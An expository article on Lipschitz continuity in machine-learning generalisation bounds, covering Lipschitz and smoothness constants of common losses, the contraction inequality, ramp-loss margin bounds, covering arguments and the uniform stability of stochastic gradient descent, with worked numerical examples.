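# Lipschitz assumptions in generalisation theory and the weaker conditions proposed to replace them

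## What does it mean for a loss or a model to be Lipschitz?

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a learned model performs on new data than on its training data. Many of these theorems assume Lipschitz continuity. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Balcan, Goyal and Sharma (2025), in *Distribution-dependent Generalization Bounds for Tuning Linear Regression Across Tasks*, list this condition among the common assumptions behind generalisation bounds. Lei and Ying (2020), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, call it essential to the usual stability proofs for stochastic gradient descent, the algorithm behind most neural network training. However, the two papers apply the condition to different functions.

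### The learning problem

An example z is a pair (x, y) of an input and a target, such as an e-mail and the label "spam" or "not spam". Examples come independently from one unknown probability distribution. A hypothesis is a rule that turns x into a prediction, and a vector of parameters w, such as the weights of a neural network, fixes which rule it is. The loss f(w; z) is a non-negative number that measures how badly the hypothesis w does on the example z. For a training set S of n examples there are then two averages:

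training loss: F_S(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(w; zᵢ)

population loss: F(w) = E f(w; z), the expected loss on a new example

The generalisation gap is F(w) − F_S(w), where w is what the learning algorithm returns. For a w fixed in advance, the law of large numbers makes this difference small, but the algorithm chooses w after seeing S, so this argument does not apply. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) describes a spam filter that memorises every message users have labelled as spam and discards only exact matches. Its training loss is zero, but it lets through every spam message it has not already seen.

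### The definition

A function g is L-Lipschitz on a set C if, for all u and v in C,

‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ L ‖u − v‖.

The smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant. For a differentiable real-valued function on a convex set, it equals the supremum of the gradient's norm over that set. The absolute value has constant 1, by the triangle inequality. The linear function ⟨v, u⟩ + b has constant ‖v‖, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If g₁ has constant L₁ and g₂ has constant L₂, their composition has constant at most L₁L₂, which makes the condition convenient for networks built out of layers.

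The definition depends on both the set C and the norm. A function can have a small Lipschitz constant on one set but none on a larger one, and its constant can change with the norm.

### The loss in the prediction, the loss in the parameters, the model in its input

Balcan and colleagues assume the loss is Lipschitz as a function of the prediction, meaning that if two predictions for the same example differ by t, their losses differ by at most Lt for some constant L. Lei and Ying start from the loss f(w; z) as a function of the parameters w, where the standard assumption is that the gradient with respect to w has norm at most G for every w and every example z. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) holds the parameters fixed and studies the model as a function of its input, where the Lipschitz constant measures the worst-case sensitivity of the output to a small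 perturbation of the input.

These uses are easy to confuse. *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (2023) lists Lipschitz continuity as a property that a loss may have, but illustrates it with research on networks whose input-output map has a small Lipschitz constant. That is a property of the model and doesn't depend on the loss.

A linear model shows that the constants can differ. Let the prediction be a = ⟨w, x⟩ and the loss |a − y|, with w = (3, 4) and x = (5, 12). The loss has constant 1 as a function of the prediction. It has constant ‖x‖ = 13 as a function of the parameters, with x fixed, because changing w moves the prediction by at most 13 times the size of the change. The model has constant ‖w‖ = 5 as a function of its input, with w fixed.

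The loss's Lipschitz constant in the parameters, 13, depends only on the data, while the model's constant in its input, 5, depends only on the learned weights. Suppose a programmer multiplies every input by 255, so that pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, and divides every weight by 255. The predictions don't change, but the loss's constant rises 255-fold and the model's constant falls 255-fold. A theorem that covers all examples needs the largest ‖x‖ in the data, so a bound on the slope in the parameters is partly an assumption about the scale of the inputs.

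The constants differ even more with squared loss. The gradient of (⟨w, x⟩ − y)² with respect to w is 2(⟨w, x⟩ − y)x, which grows without limit as w grows. The loss now has no finite Lipschitz constant in the prediction or in the parameters, while the model's constant in its input is still 5. Lei and Ying note that the bounded-gradient assumption therefore rules out ordinary least squares unless w is restricted to a bounded set.

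The model's own Lipschitz constant in its parameters links the loss's constant in the prediction to its constant in the parameters. Kreisler, Carmon and Hinder (2026), in *Clipping the Price of Adaptivity at the Tail*, write the objective as a loss h applied to a model m. By the chain rule, the gradient norm of the objective is at most the gradient norm of h times the operator norm of the derivative of m, which is the largest factor by which that derivative can stretch a vector. For a linear classifier with cross-entropy loss, they prove equality at every point, with ‖x‖ as the model's factor. This inequality holds at each point, whereas a bound that multiplies the two Lipschitz constants takes the largest value of each factor separately. That product can be far larger than the objective's Lipschitz constant, because the loss may be flat where the model is steep. The hinge loss, for example,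 is flat once a point is classified correctly with enough margin, so the model's steepness there adds nothing to the slope of the objective but still counts in the product.

For deep networks, the model's factor is usually the harder one to control. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) considers networks with ℓ hidden layers, largest layer width d, n parameters of size at most B, and an activation function (the non-linear function between layers) with Lipschitz constant C. If no parameter changes by more than δ, then for inputs with coordinates between −1 and 1 the output changes by at most (2CBd)^ℓ · n · δ. With B = C = 1, width 100 and three hidden layers, the factor in front of n is 8 million. Actual networks may stay far below this upper limit, but a proof without a tighter bound must use the full factor.

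A local Lipschitz constant is measured only near given points, such as the training data. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) distinguishes between a network's largest gradient norm over its whole domain, over the data and their neighbourhood, and over the training set alone. For the function x², the largest slope at the points 1 and 2 is 4, and the largest between −10 and 10 is 20, but over the whole line the slope is unbounded. A constant measured at the training points is therefore only a lower bound on the global constant, and some components, including standard self-attention, have no finite global constant.

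### The common losses

In two-class problems, let y be +1 or −1 and let a be a real-valued score whose sign is the predicted class. The hinge loss max(0, 1 − ya) has slope 0 or −y, so its Lipschitz constant with respect to a is 1. The logistic loss log(1 + exp(−ya)) also has constant 1, because the size of its slope, 1/(1 + exp(ya)), approaches 1 but never reaches it. The absolute loss |a − y|, used for regression, has the same constant. With more than two classes, the hinge loss compares the score of the correct class with the highest score among the others. These two scores can change in opposite directions, so the constant in the Euclidean norm becomes √2, as *Generalization and Risk Bounds for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) proves.

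Squared loss has no constant on the whole line. Write s = a − y for the error and suppose that some L did work for s². Between s = 0 and s = 1 + L the loss changes by (1 + L)², which exceeds L(1 + L), the most that L would permit. On a bounded interval the trouble disappears. If |s| ≤ r and |t| ≤ r, then

|s² − t²| = |s + t| · |s − t| ≤ 2r |s − t|,

so the constant is 2r. When predictions and targets both have size at most B, the error has size at most 2B and the constant is 4B (or 2B for authors who put a factor ½ in front of the square). Balcan and colleagues reach the same place from a bound on the loss itself: if the squared loss never exceeds M, the error never exceeds √M and the slope never exceeds 2√M.

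How well this repair works depends on what bounds the predictions. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) mentions output functions such as tanh and sigmoid, which do bound them. It also mentions gradient clipping, which shrinks large gradients during training. This is a weaker reason because clipping limits the size of each update but doesn't make the loss function less steep. For unbounded regression, the paper recommends the absolute loss or the Huber loss, which is quadratic near the target and linear further away.

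Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers with many classes, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. It has no Lipschitz constant as a function of p, because the magnitude of its slope, 1/p, grows without limit as p approaches zero. Between p = 0.01 and p = 0.001, the loss rises by 2.3 while p falls by only 0.009, so the average slope has a magnitude of about 256.

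Networks normally compute these probabilities from raw scores, the logits, through the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum. As a function of the logits the loss is Lipschitz. The derivation in *A Generalization Bound for a Family of Implicit Networks* (2024) makes the reason visible. Differentiating the logarithm produces the dangerous factor 1/p, but the derivative of softmax contributes a factor p, and the two cancel. What remains is the gradient

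softmax(logits) − e,

where e has a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Both terms are probability vectors, and two probability vectors are never more than √2 apart in Euclidean distance. A confident prediction of the wrong class comes as close to √2 as one likes, so the constant cannot be lowered for all numbers of classes and all logits. The implicit-networks paper itself settles for 2, because it adds the norms of the two vectors instead of measuring the distance between them. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) works out other norms as well: the constant is 2 if the largest change in any single logit measures the change, and 1 if the sum of the absolute changes does.

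The 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one, is discontinuous in the score. Scores of 0.001 and −0.001 can have losses of 0 and 1, which gives a slope of 500 between them, and the slope grows without limit as the two scores approach zero. Theorems about classification error therefore often use a Lipschitz loss that is never smaller than the 0-1 loss. Examples are the hinge loss and the ramp loss, a hinge loss capped at 1, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use to bound the error of support vector machines, a family of linear classifiers.

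### Smoothness, Hölder gradients and the self-bounding property

A Lipschitz condition limits slope. Smoothness limits how fast the slope changes. A differentiable function g is β-smooth if its gradient is β-Lipschitz:

‖∇g(u) − ∇g(v)‖ ≤ β ‖u − v‖.

A function can be Lipschitz without being smooth, and smooth without being Lipschitz. The absolute value is Lipschitz because its slope is bounded, but it is not smooth because it has a kink at zero. The function x² is 2-smooth, since its derivative is 2x, but it is not Lipschitz on the whole real line. The logistic loss is both Lipschitz and smooth, with smoothness constant β = 1/4.

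For cross-entropy as a function of the logits, the gradient is softmax minus a fixed vector, so β is the Lipschitz constant of softmax. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that this constant is 1/2, where earlier work typically used 1. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* gives a range of 0 to 1/4 for the eigenvalues of the second-derivative matrix, but the upper bound is too low. With two classes at probability 1/2 each, the matrix has 1/4 on its diagonal and −1/4 off it, so its larger eigenvalue is 1/2.

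| Loss | Lipschitz constant | Smoothness constant β |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge (two classes) | 1 | none |
| Absolute | 1 | none |
| Logistic | 1 | 1/4 |
| Squared, without the factor ½ | none on the line; 4B when predictions and targets have size at most B | 2 |
| Cross-entropy in the logits | √2 | 1/2 |
| Cross-entropy in the probability | none | none |
| 0-1 | none | none |

These constants are with respect to the prediction or, for cross-entropy, the argument named in the table. For a linear model ⟨w, x⟩, switching from the prediction to the parameters w multiplies the Lipschitz constant by ‖x‖ and the smoothness constant by ‖x‖².

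Hölder continuous gradients fill the space between the two conditions. For a power α between 0 and 1, the requirement is

‖∇g(u) − ∇g(v)‖ ≤ H ‖u − v‖^α.

At α = 1 this condition is smoothness. At α = 0 it requires only that no two gradients differ by more than H, so every gradient has norm at most H plus the norm at any one reference point, which makes the function Lipschitz. Lei and Ying also allow functions with kinks, using a subgradient (for a convex function, the slope of a line or plane that touches the graph from below) in place of the gradient. Their examples are the q-th powers of the hinge and absolute losses, with q between 1 and 2, for which α = q − 1. For instance, the loss |s|^1.5, where s is the error, has a slope of size 1.5√|s|, which grows without limit, so the loss is not Lipschitz. The slope also changes infinitely fast at zero, so the loss is not smooth, but its gradient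 is Hölder continuous with α = 1/2.

For non-negative functions smoothness has a consequence that several replacements for the Lipschitz assumption rely on. If g is β-smooth, integrating its gradient along the segment from u to v gives

g(v) ≤ g(u) + ⟨∇g(u), v − u⟩ + (β/2) ‖v − u‖².

Now choose v = u − ∇g(u)/β, a gradient step of length ‖∇g(u)‖/β. The middle term becomes −‖∇g(u)‖²/β and the last becomes +‖∇g(u)‖²/(2β), so

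g(v) ≤ g(u) − ‖∇g(u)‖²/(2β).

Since g(v) is at least zero,

‖∇g(u)‖² ≤ 2β g(u).

Under the self-bounding property, the squared gradient norm of a nonnegative β-smooth loss is at most 2β times the loss. The function x², for which β = 2, meets this bound with equality at every point, since its squared slope and 2β times its value are both 4x². A smooth loss can therefore be very steep where it is large, but it has to be nearly flat where it is nearly zero. With β = 1, for example, the gradient norm is at most about 0.14 where the loss is 0.01.

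The proof requires g to be smooth and non-negative at the point where the step lands, as well as at the starting point. For example, g(x) = x is non-negative and has a constant gradient on the interval from 0 to 1, but at 0 its value is 0 and its slope is 1. The step from 0 leaves the interval, so the proof fails. Losses such as the squared and logistic losses avoid this problem because they are smooth and non-negative on the whole line.

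A weaker version of the bound for smooth losses holds when the gradient is only Hölder continuous. *Differentially Private SGD with Non-Smooth Losses* (2021) states that if a convex, non-negative loss has a Hölder continuous gradient with exponent α, the gradient norm is at most a constant times the loss raised to the power α/(1 + α). At α = 1 the power is 1/2, as in the smooth case. As α falls towards 0, so does the power, and the bound approaches a constant that doesn't depend on the value of the loss.

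### The main families of proof

Uniform convergence means that training and population loss are close for every hypothesis in a class at once, so that it no longer matters which one the algorithm picks. Two measures of the size of a class serve this purpose. The Rademacher complexity of a class 𝓕 of functions on a sample z₁, …, zₙ is

(1/n) E sup Σᵢ σᵢ g(zᵢ),

where the supremum runs over all g in 𝓕 and the expectation over independent random signs σᵢ, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. It measures how well the class can correlate with pure noise: a single function scores 0, and a class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the sample scores 1. The covering number of a set at radius r is the smallest number of balls of radius r that together contain it. A segment of length 1 needs 10 balls at r = 0.05, and a d-dimensional cube of side 1 needs 10^d if the largest coordinate difference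 measures distance.

Stability arguments concern the algorithm instead of the class. An algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes its expected loss at any point by at most ε. Lei and Ying recall the standard result that the expected generalisation gap of such an algorithm is at most ε.

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") apply to predictors with random parameters. They limit the generalisation gap using the divergence between the parameters' distribution after training and a reference distribution chosen without using the training data. Mutual-information bounds limit the expected gap using the amount of information the learned parameters carry about the training set, so an algorithm whose output depends only weakly on its training sample has a small expected gap.

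## What work does the Lipschitz constant do in a generalisation proof?

A generalisation proof often bounds the distance between two predictions, two parameter vectors or two inputs, but the generalisation gap is a difference between losses. The Lipschitz condition converts a bound on one of those distances into a bound on the change in the loss or the prediction. Four standard proofs use the condition at different points, so the size of the Lipschitz constant L matters far more in some than in others.

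Unless stated otherwise, the examples below assume n = 10,000 training points and a loss between 0 and 1. The generalisation gap then cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 1 or more is vacuous.

### The contraction inequality

Uniform convergence proofs start with a second, imaginary sample. Sutherland (2024), in *CPSC 532D — Statistical Learning Theory*, a set of lecture notes, gives the argument in full. The population loss of a hypothesis h equals its expected average loss on a fresh sample S′ of n examples, so the expected worst gap over a class H is at most

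E sup (F_S′(h) − F_S(h)), with the supremum over all h in H.

The two samples have the same distribution, and exchanging their i-th examples changes nothing in expectation. The i-th difference can therefore carry a random sign σᵢ. Splitting the supremum into one part for each sample then gives

E sup (F(h) − F_S(h)) ≤ 2 E Rad(ℓ∘H),

where Rad is the Rademacher complexity and ℓ∘H is the class of functions that map an example to the loss of some h on it. Replacing one training example moves the worst gap by at most 1/n, because the loss lies between 0 and 1. McDiarmid's inequality, a theorem about functions that no single input can change much, then shows that with probability at least 1 − δ every h in H satisfies

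F(h) − F_S(h) ≤ 2 E Rad(ℓ∘H) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

For δ = 0.05 the last term is 0.012. Nothing so far depends on continuity.

Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved risk bounds in terms of such complexities and applied them to decision trees, neural networks and support vector machines. The difficulty in using them is that ℓ∘H is a class of losses, while what one usually knows about is the class of predictions. The contraction inequality connects the two. If the loss on every example is L-Lipschitz in the prediction, then

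Rad(ℓ∘H) ≤ L · Rad(H).

The proof removes the loss from one example at a time. Write a = (a₁, …, aₙ) for the predictions of one hypothesis on the sample, b for those of another, and φ for the loss on the first example. With σ₂, …, σₙ fixed, averaging over the two values of σ₁ gives

½ sup [φ(a₁) − φ(b₁) + Σᵢ σᵢ(aᵢ + bᵢ)],

where the sum runs from i = 2 to n and the supremum over all pairs a and b. The constant enters in the next line:

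φ(a₁) − φ(b₁) ≤ L |a₁ − b₁|.

Swapping a and b does not change the rest of the expression, so one can label them so that a₁ ≥ b₁ and drop the absolute value. This gives the original expression with L·a₁ in place of φ(a₁). Repeating the step for the other examples replaces every loss with L times the prediction.

This argument doesn't require the loss to be convex or differentiable, and the loss function can differ between examples, for instance because their labels differ. If the i-th loss has its own constant Lᵢ, the same steps multiply the i-th prediction by Lᵢ, so a large constant for one example doesn't have to be applied to the others. But each Lᵢ is still the steepest slope over all the predictions that the class can make on that example, including ones that no trained model would make.

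Maurer (2016), in *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities*, traces the inequality to a theorem in Ledoux and Talagrand's 1991 book on probability. That theorem puts absolute values around the sums and has an extra factor of two. Learning theorists later realised that most of their applications did not need the absolute values, and Meir and Zhang found the short proof of the version without them.

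For linear predictors the remaining complexity is easy to calculate. Let H contain the functions ⟨w, x⟩ with ‖w‖ ≤ B, and let every input satisfy ‖x‖ ≤ R. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

sup ⟨w, Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ⟩ = B ‖Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ‖.

The expected square of the norm on the right is Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖², because the products of different signs average to zero, and this sum is at most nR². Hence Rad(H) ≤ BR/√n, and the gap is at most

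2LBR/√n + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

With B = R = 1, the complexity of the class is at most 0.01. A loss with L = 1 then gives a bound of 0.02 + 0.012 = 0.032. At L = 10 the bound is 0.21, and at L = 50 it is vacuous. Logistic loss can exceed 1, but for these predictors its values span an interval of length BR = 1, so the bound of 0.032 also applies to logistic regression.

The number of input coordinates doesn't appear in this bound. Sutherland also shows that, in a bound on the expected gap, the root mean square of ‖x‖ can replace R, so the inputs don't need a hard limit and can be Gaussian. The dependence on L is harder to relax. In Balcan and colleagues' 2025 bound for tuning regularisation across T regression tasks, L still multiplies the leading term, which has √T in its denominator.

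### The ramp loss and margins

The 0-1 loss has no Lipschitz constant, so the contraction inequality gives no bound for it. No other proof could give a bound proportional to BR/√n either. Multiplying every weight vector in the class by 0.001 makes B a thousand times smaller but doesn't change the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, so every 0-1 loss stays the same. The bound would therefore shrink towards zero while the classifiers and their generalisation gaps did not change. For this reason, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David rule out bounds of this form for the 0-1 loss.

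Their remedy is the ramp loss, which depends on the margin y⟨w, x⟩. The margin is positive when the classifier is right, and its absolute value grows as the score ⟨w, x⟩ moves away from zero. For a chosen width γ, the ramp loss is 1 when the margin is zero or less, falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises to γ, and stays at 0 after that. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use γ = 1. For any γ, the slope has magnitude 1/γ, so the loss has Lipschitz constant L = 1/γ as a function of the margin.

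The ramp loss is never smaller than the 0-1 loss. It is also never larger than a loss that counts 1 for every example with margin below γ. Applying the contraction bound to the ramp loss therefore gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error rate on new data ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + 2BR/(γ√n) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

Suppose that B = R = 1 and that 3% of the training examples have a margin below 0.1. Then the error rate on new data is at most 0.03 + 0.2 + 0.012, or about 24%. A smaller γ would reduce the first term but increase the second, which reaches 1 at γ = 0.02. The theorem requires γ to be chosen in advance. Anyone who picks it after looking at the data has to apply the theorem to a list of values such as 1, 1/2, 1/4, ..., with a smaller δ for each, which makes the bound slightly larger. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David do the same with a list of norms.

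A margin means little without the scale of the inputs, because multiplying every x by ten multiplies every margin by ten. The bound accounts for this by depending on B, R and γ only through the ratio BR/γ.

Margin bounds help most when the input has many coordinates. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the example of deciding whether a short text is about sport, where each coordinate of x records whether a particular dictionary word occurs in the text. The dictionary has more than 100,000 words, so a bound based on dimension is of order √(100,000/n). But R² is only the number of distinct words in a text, and a few dozen weighted words may be enough to recognise the topic. They estimate that B²R² is below 10,000, which makes the margin term about a third as large.

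Another way to handle the 0-1 loss loses this advantage. If a classifier outputs only +1 or −1, the loss needs to be defined only at those two outputs, and Sutherland draws a straight line between them. The line has slope 1/2, so the contraction inequality applies. But H is now the class of signs, which jump as w changes, so the discontinuity is in the class instead of the loss. The complexity of H depends on the number N of sign patterns it can produce on the sample, and is at most √(2 log N/n). For linear classifiers in d dimensions, N can grow roughly like n^d, so the bound depends on the dimension again.

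The ramp loss usually appears only in the analysis. It isn't convex, and minimising it is computationally intractable, so support vector machines minimise the hinge loss instead.

### Models with several outputs

A classifier with K classes produces K scores, and the one-dimensional contraction inequality doesn't cover this case. Maurer proved that if the loss is L-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm of the score vector, then

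Rad(ℓ∘H) ≤ √2 · L · (1/n) E sup Σᵢ Σₖ σᵢₖ hₖ(xᵢ),

with a separate random sign for every example and every score. For a linear model whose weight matrix has squared entries summing to at most B², the right-hand side is at most √2 · LBR√(K/n). Cross-entropy has L = √2, so with B = R = 1 the complexity is at most 0.063 for 10 classes and 0.63 for 1,000 classes. The gap bound is twice as large, which makes it vacuous for 1,000 classes.

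Maurer shows that a natural version of the inequality, with one sign per example and the norm of the vector Σᵢ σᵢh(xᵢ) on the right, is false.

The choice of norm affects how the bound grows with the number of classes, K. *ℓ∞ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity* (2019) covers losses that are Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the distance between two score vectors by the largest change in any one score. Its bound is the Lipschitz constant L times the largest complexity of any single score, times √K and some logarithmic factors. Applying Maurer's inequality score by score gives a factor of K instead of √K. Cross-entropy is Lipschitz in both the ℓ∞ norm and the Euclidean norm that Maurer's inequality uses, with similar constants, so the 2019 bound can be much tighter when there are many classes.

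These inequalities are still in regular use. *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning* (2025) applies Maurer's version several times, and notes that this step "crucially relies" on the loss being Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm.

### Covering a ball of parameters

Covering arguments work directly with the parameters and don't use random signs. Suppose the parameter vector w lies in a d-dimensional ball of radius B and the loss f(w; z) is L-Lipschitz in w. For a linear model, L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the prediction, multiplied by ‖x‖.

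The proof starts with a finite set of points such that every w in the ball lies within η of one of them. Sutherland shows by comparing volumes that (3B/η)^d points are enough when η is at most B. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average deviates from its mean, limits the gap at each point. The gap is then small at all of these points at once if the failure probability allowed at each is δ divided by the number of points.

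That leaves the rest of the ball. If v is the chosen point nearest to w, the gaps at w and v differ by at most

|F(w) − F(v)| + |F_S(w) − F_S(v)| ≤ 2Lη,

and this is the only line that uses the Lipschitz condition. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap at every w is therefore at most

2Lη + √((d log(3B/η) + log(1/δ))/(2n)).

The proof is free to choose η. Sutherland sets it to B/√(8n), without regard to L, and L then multiplies the first term of the final bound. Setting η = 1/(2L√n) instead, which is allowed whenever 2LB√n is at least 1, makes the first term 1/√n and gives

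gap ≤ 1/√n + √((d log(6LB√n) + log(1/δ))/(2n)).

This is of order √(d log(LBn)/n), so L now appears only inside a logarithm. The table compares the result with the contraction bound for a linear model with d = 100, B = R = 1 and δ = 0.05.

| L | Contraction bound | Covering bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.27 |

When the loss has a small Lipschitz constant L, the contraction bound is about one sixth of the covering bound. The two are nearly equal at L = 10. At L = 1000, the Lipschitz constant of a ramp loss with γ = 0.001, only the covering bound is non-vacuous.

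The covering proof also works under a slightly weaker condition on the loss, because only the averages F and F_S need to be Lipschitz. Their constants are at most the averages of the constants on single examples, so a few steep examples have little effect. Sutherland calls some form of Lipschitz condition "definitely necessary" for this argument, but suggests that a constant that varies across the parameter space could be enough if it is tracked more carefully.

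For neural networks, taking the logarithm greatly reduces the effect of a large Lipschitz constant. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* treats a class of networks as the image of a cube of parameters under a Lipschitz map, which turns a covering of the cube into a covering of the class. In the earlier example with three hidden layers of width 100, the map's Lipschitz constant was 8 million times the number of parameters, but the natural logarithm of 8 million is only about 16.

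The number of parameters increases the bound more, because it replaces d outside the logarithm. With 100 inputs, that network has about 30,000 parameters. Even if the logarithm were as small as 1, the bound with 10,000 examples would be at least √(30,000/20,000), or about 1.2. The same problem arises for any network with many more parameters than training examples, however small its Lipschitz constant.

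### Covering every Lipschitz function of the input

One can also ignore the parameters and assume only that the model is an L-Lipschitz function of its input. The function class is then, for example, all functions from the d-dimensional unit cube to the interval from 0 to 1 that change by at most L times the largest coordinate difference between two inputs.

To cover this class to within ε, cut the cube into cells of side ε/L. There are (L/ε)^d of them. Round the function's value at the centre of each cell to the nearest multiple of ε, and use the rounded value throughout the cell. The Lipschitz condition enters twice. Within a cell, no point is further than ε/(2L) from the centre, so the function strays from its central value by at most ε/2. Rounding adds at most another ε/2, for a total error of at most ε. And since the centres of neighbouring cells are ε/L apart, their values differ by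 at most ε, so their rounded values differ by at most one step. A path that visits the cells one after another, each next to the last, therefore has only three options at every cell after the first: up one step, down one step or no change. The number N of rounded functions satisfies

log N ≤ (L/ε)^d · log 3 + log(1 + 1/ε).

With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, there are 10 cells in one dimension and 10 billion in ten dimensions. In d dimensions, doubling L multiplies the number of cells by 2^d.

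Suppose the loss is the absolute loss and the targets also lie between 0 and 1. Replacing a function with its rounded version changes each loss by at most ε, so the gap is at most 2ε + √((log N + log(1/δ))/(2n)). Balancing the two terms gives an ε of order L^(d/(d+2)) · n^(−1/(d+2)). Chaining, a more refined argument that combines coverings at many radii, improves the bound to order L · n^(−1/d) when d is greater than 2.

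This rate is very slow in high dimensions. With L = 1 and 10,000 examples, n^(−1/d) is 0.1 for d = 4, 0.40 for d = 10 and 0.91 for d = 100. Halving the bound, or keeping it fixed while L doubles, takes 2^d times as many examples, which is about a thousand times as many for d = 10.

A better proof would not remove the problem, as the following example shows. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the cell centres and every target is 0. For any training sample, consider a function that is 0 on every cell containing a training example and rises to a peak of height ε/2 at the centre of each empty cell, meaning a cell with no training example. This function is L-Lipschitz, because each peak is a distance ε/(2L) from the edge of its cell. Its training loss is zero. If there are at least twice as many cells as training examples, at least half the cells are empty, so its population loss is at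 least ε/4. If ε is chosen so that there are exactly twice as many cells as examples, the gap is at least (L/4) · (2n)^(−1/d), which falls with n at the same slow rate as the upper bound.

The d in these formulas can be smaller than the number of input coordinates. The cells only have to cover the region where the data lie, so images that vary in ten independent ways behave like ten-dimensional inputs, however many pixels they have. Still, a small Lipschitz constant in the input does not by itself guarantee a small gap, and bounds for networks, such as the spectral-norm margin bound, also restrict the weights.

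### The stability of stochastic gradient descent

A stability proof follows one algorithm and ignores hypotheses that the algorithm never reaches. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, applied this approach to stochastic gradient descent. At step t the algorithm picks a training example at random and moves the parameters by

w_{t+1} = w_t − α_t ∇f(w_t; z),

where α_t is the step size. Earlier generalisation bounds for this method allowed only a single pass over the data, while theirs allow many.

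Suppose that for every z the loss is convex, β-smooth and L-Lipschitz in w, and that every step size is at most 2/β. Take two training sets that differ in one example, and run the algorithm on both from the same starting point with the same random choices. The distance δ_t between the two parameter vectors w_t and w_t′ starts at zero.

At most steps the two runs use the same example. Write Δ for the difference between the parameter vectors before the step and g for the difference between their gradients. The squared distance after the step is

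‖Δ − α_t g‖² = ‖Δ‖² − 2α_t⟨g, Δ⟩ + α_t²‖g‖².

For a convex β-smooth function, ⟨g, Δ⟩ is at least ‖g‖²/β. The squared distance between the two runs after the step is therefore at most ‖Δ‖² − α_t(2/β − α_t)‖g‖². Since α_t is at most 2/β, the step does not move the runs further apart.

With probability 1/n, the algorithm picks the example in which the training sets differ. The two runs then follow gradients of different functions. Each gradient has norm at most L, so compared with a shared step, the distance can grow by at most 2α_tL. This is where L enters for the first time. Averaging over the random choice of example gives

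E δ_{t+1} ≤ E δ_t + 2α_tL/n,

and adding up the steps gives E δ_T ≤ (2L/n) Σ α_t.

This limits the distance between the parameters, but uniform stability concerns the loss. L enters for the second time in the conversion:

E |f(w_T; z) − f(w_T′; z)| ≤ L · E δ_T ≤ (2L²/n) Σ α_t.

Uniform stability bounds the expected gap, so the right-hand side bounds it too. This bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters, but it does depend on the length of training, as the paper's title suggests.

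With a step size of 0.01 and T = n = 10,000, the step sizes sum to 100 and the bound is 0.02 · L². This gives 0.02 for L = 1 and a vacuous bound of 2 for L = 10. With L = 1, ten passes over the data instead of one would raise the bound to 0.2.

A Lipschitz constant of 10 is not unusual. In logistic regression, the loss has a Lipschitz constant L with respect to the parameters equal to the largest ‖x‖, and a 28-by-28 image with pixel values between 0 and 1 can have a norm as large as 28. Dividing the inputs by ten divides L² by 100, but reproducing the original training run then requires steps 100 times as large, so the bound is unchanged.

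Gradient clipping is only a partial remedy because L has two roles. Clipping limits the first L, which comes from the size of an update, but not the second, which is the slope of the loss itself. Hardt and colleagues' claim that clipping directly limits the constant in their bounds is therefore true only of the first L. If the clipped steps still keep the two runs from moving apart, clipping at a norm of G at best turns L² into GL.

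Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of SGD*, constructed a convex, smooth, Lipschitz loss and a pair of training sets for which the stability constant is at least (L/(2n)) Σ α_t. In the worst case, therefore, the constant does grow with training time, as the upper bound allows, although the lower bound has L where the upper bound has L².

A linear loss shows that the L² in the bound is also necessary. Let f(w; z) = ⟨w, z⟩, where the examples are random vectors of length L with mean zero, and start from w = 0. The algorithm ends at w_T, which is minus the sum of the examples it picked, each multiplied by its step size. Every fixed w has a population loss of zero. The training loss is the inner product of w_T with the average training example, and the expected inner product of any one training example with that average is L²/n. The expected gap is therefore exactly (L²/n) Σ α_t,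 half of the upper bound. This loss can be negative, but the convex theorem of Hardt and colleagues still applies.

The bound stops growing with training time if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least some μ > 0 in every direction. Shared steps then bring the two runs closer together, and with a constant step size of at most 1/β, the bound is 2L²/(μn) for any number of steps. But the gradients of a strongly convex function are unbounded over the whole space, so the algorithm has to keep w inside a bounded region, and L is the largest slope there.

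Without convexity, even a shared step can push the runs apart, by a factor of up to 1 + α_tβ. Hardt and colleagues handle this case by taking decreasing steps, α_t ≤ c/t, and by using the time before the algorithm first picks the differing example. The chance that it has done so within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n, and in that event the losses differ by at most 1. Otherwise the runs are still identical at step t₀, and the steps have become small by the time they separate. Together these cases limit the stability constant to

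t₀/n + (2L²/(β(n − 1))) · (T/t₀)^(βc).

Choosing t₀ to make this sum approximately as small as possible gives

((1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1)) · (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) · T^(βc/(βc+1)).

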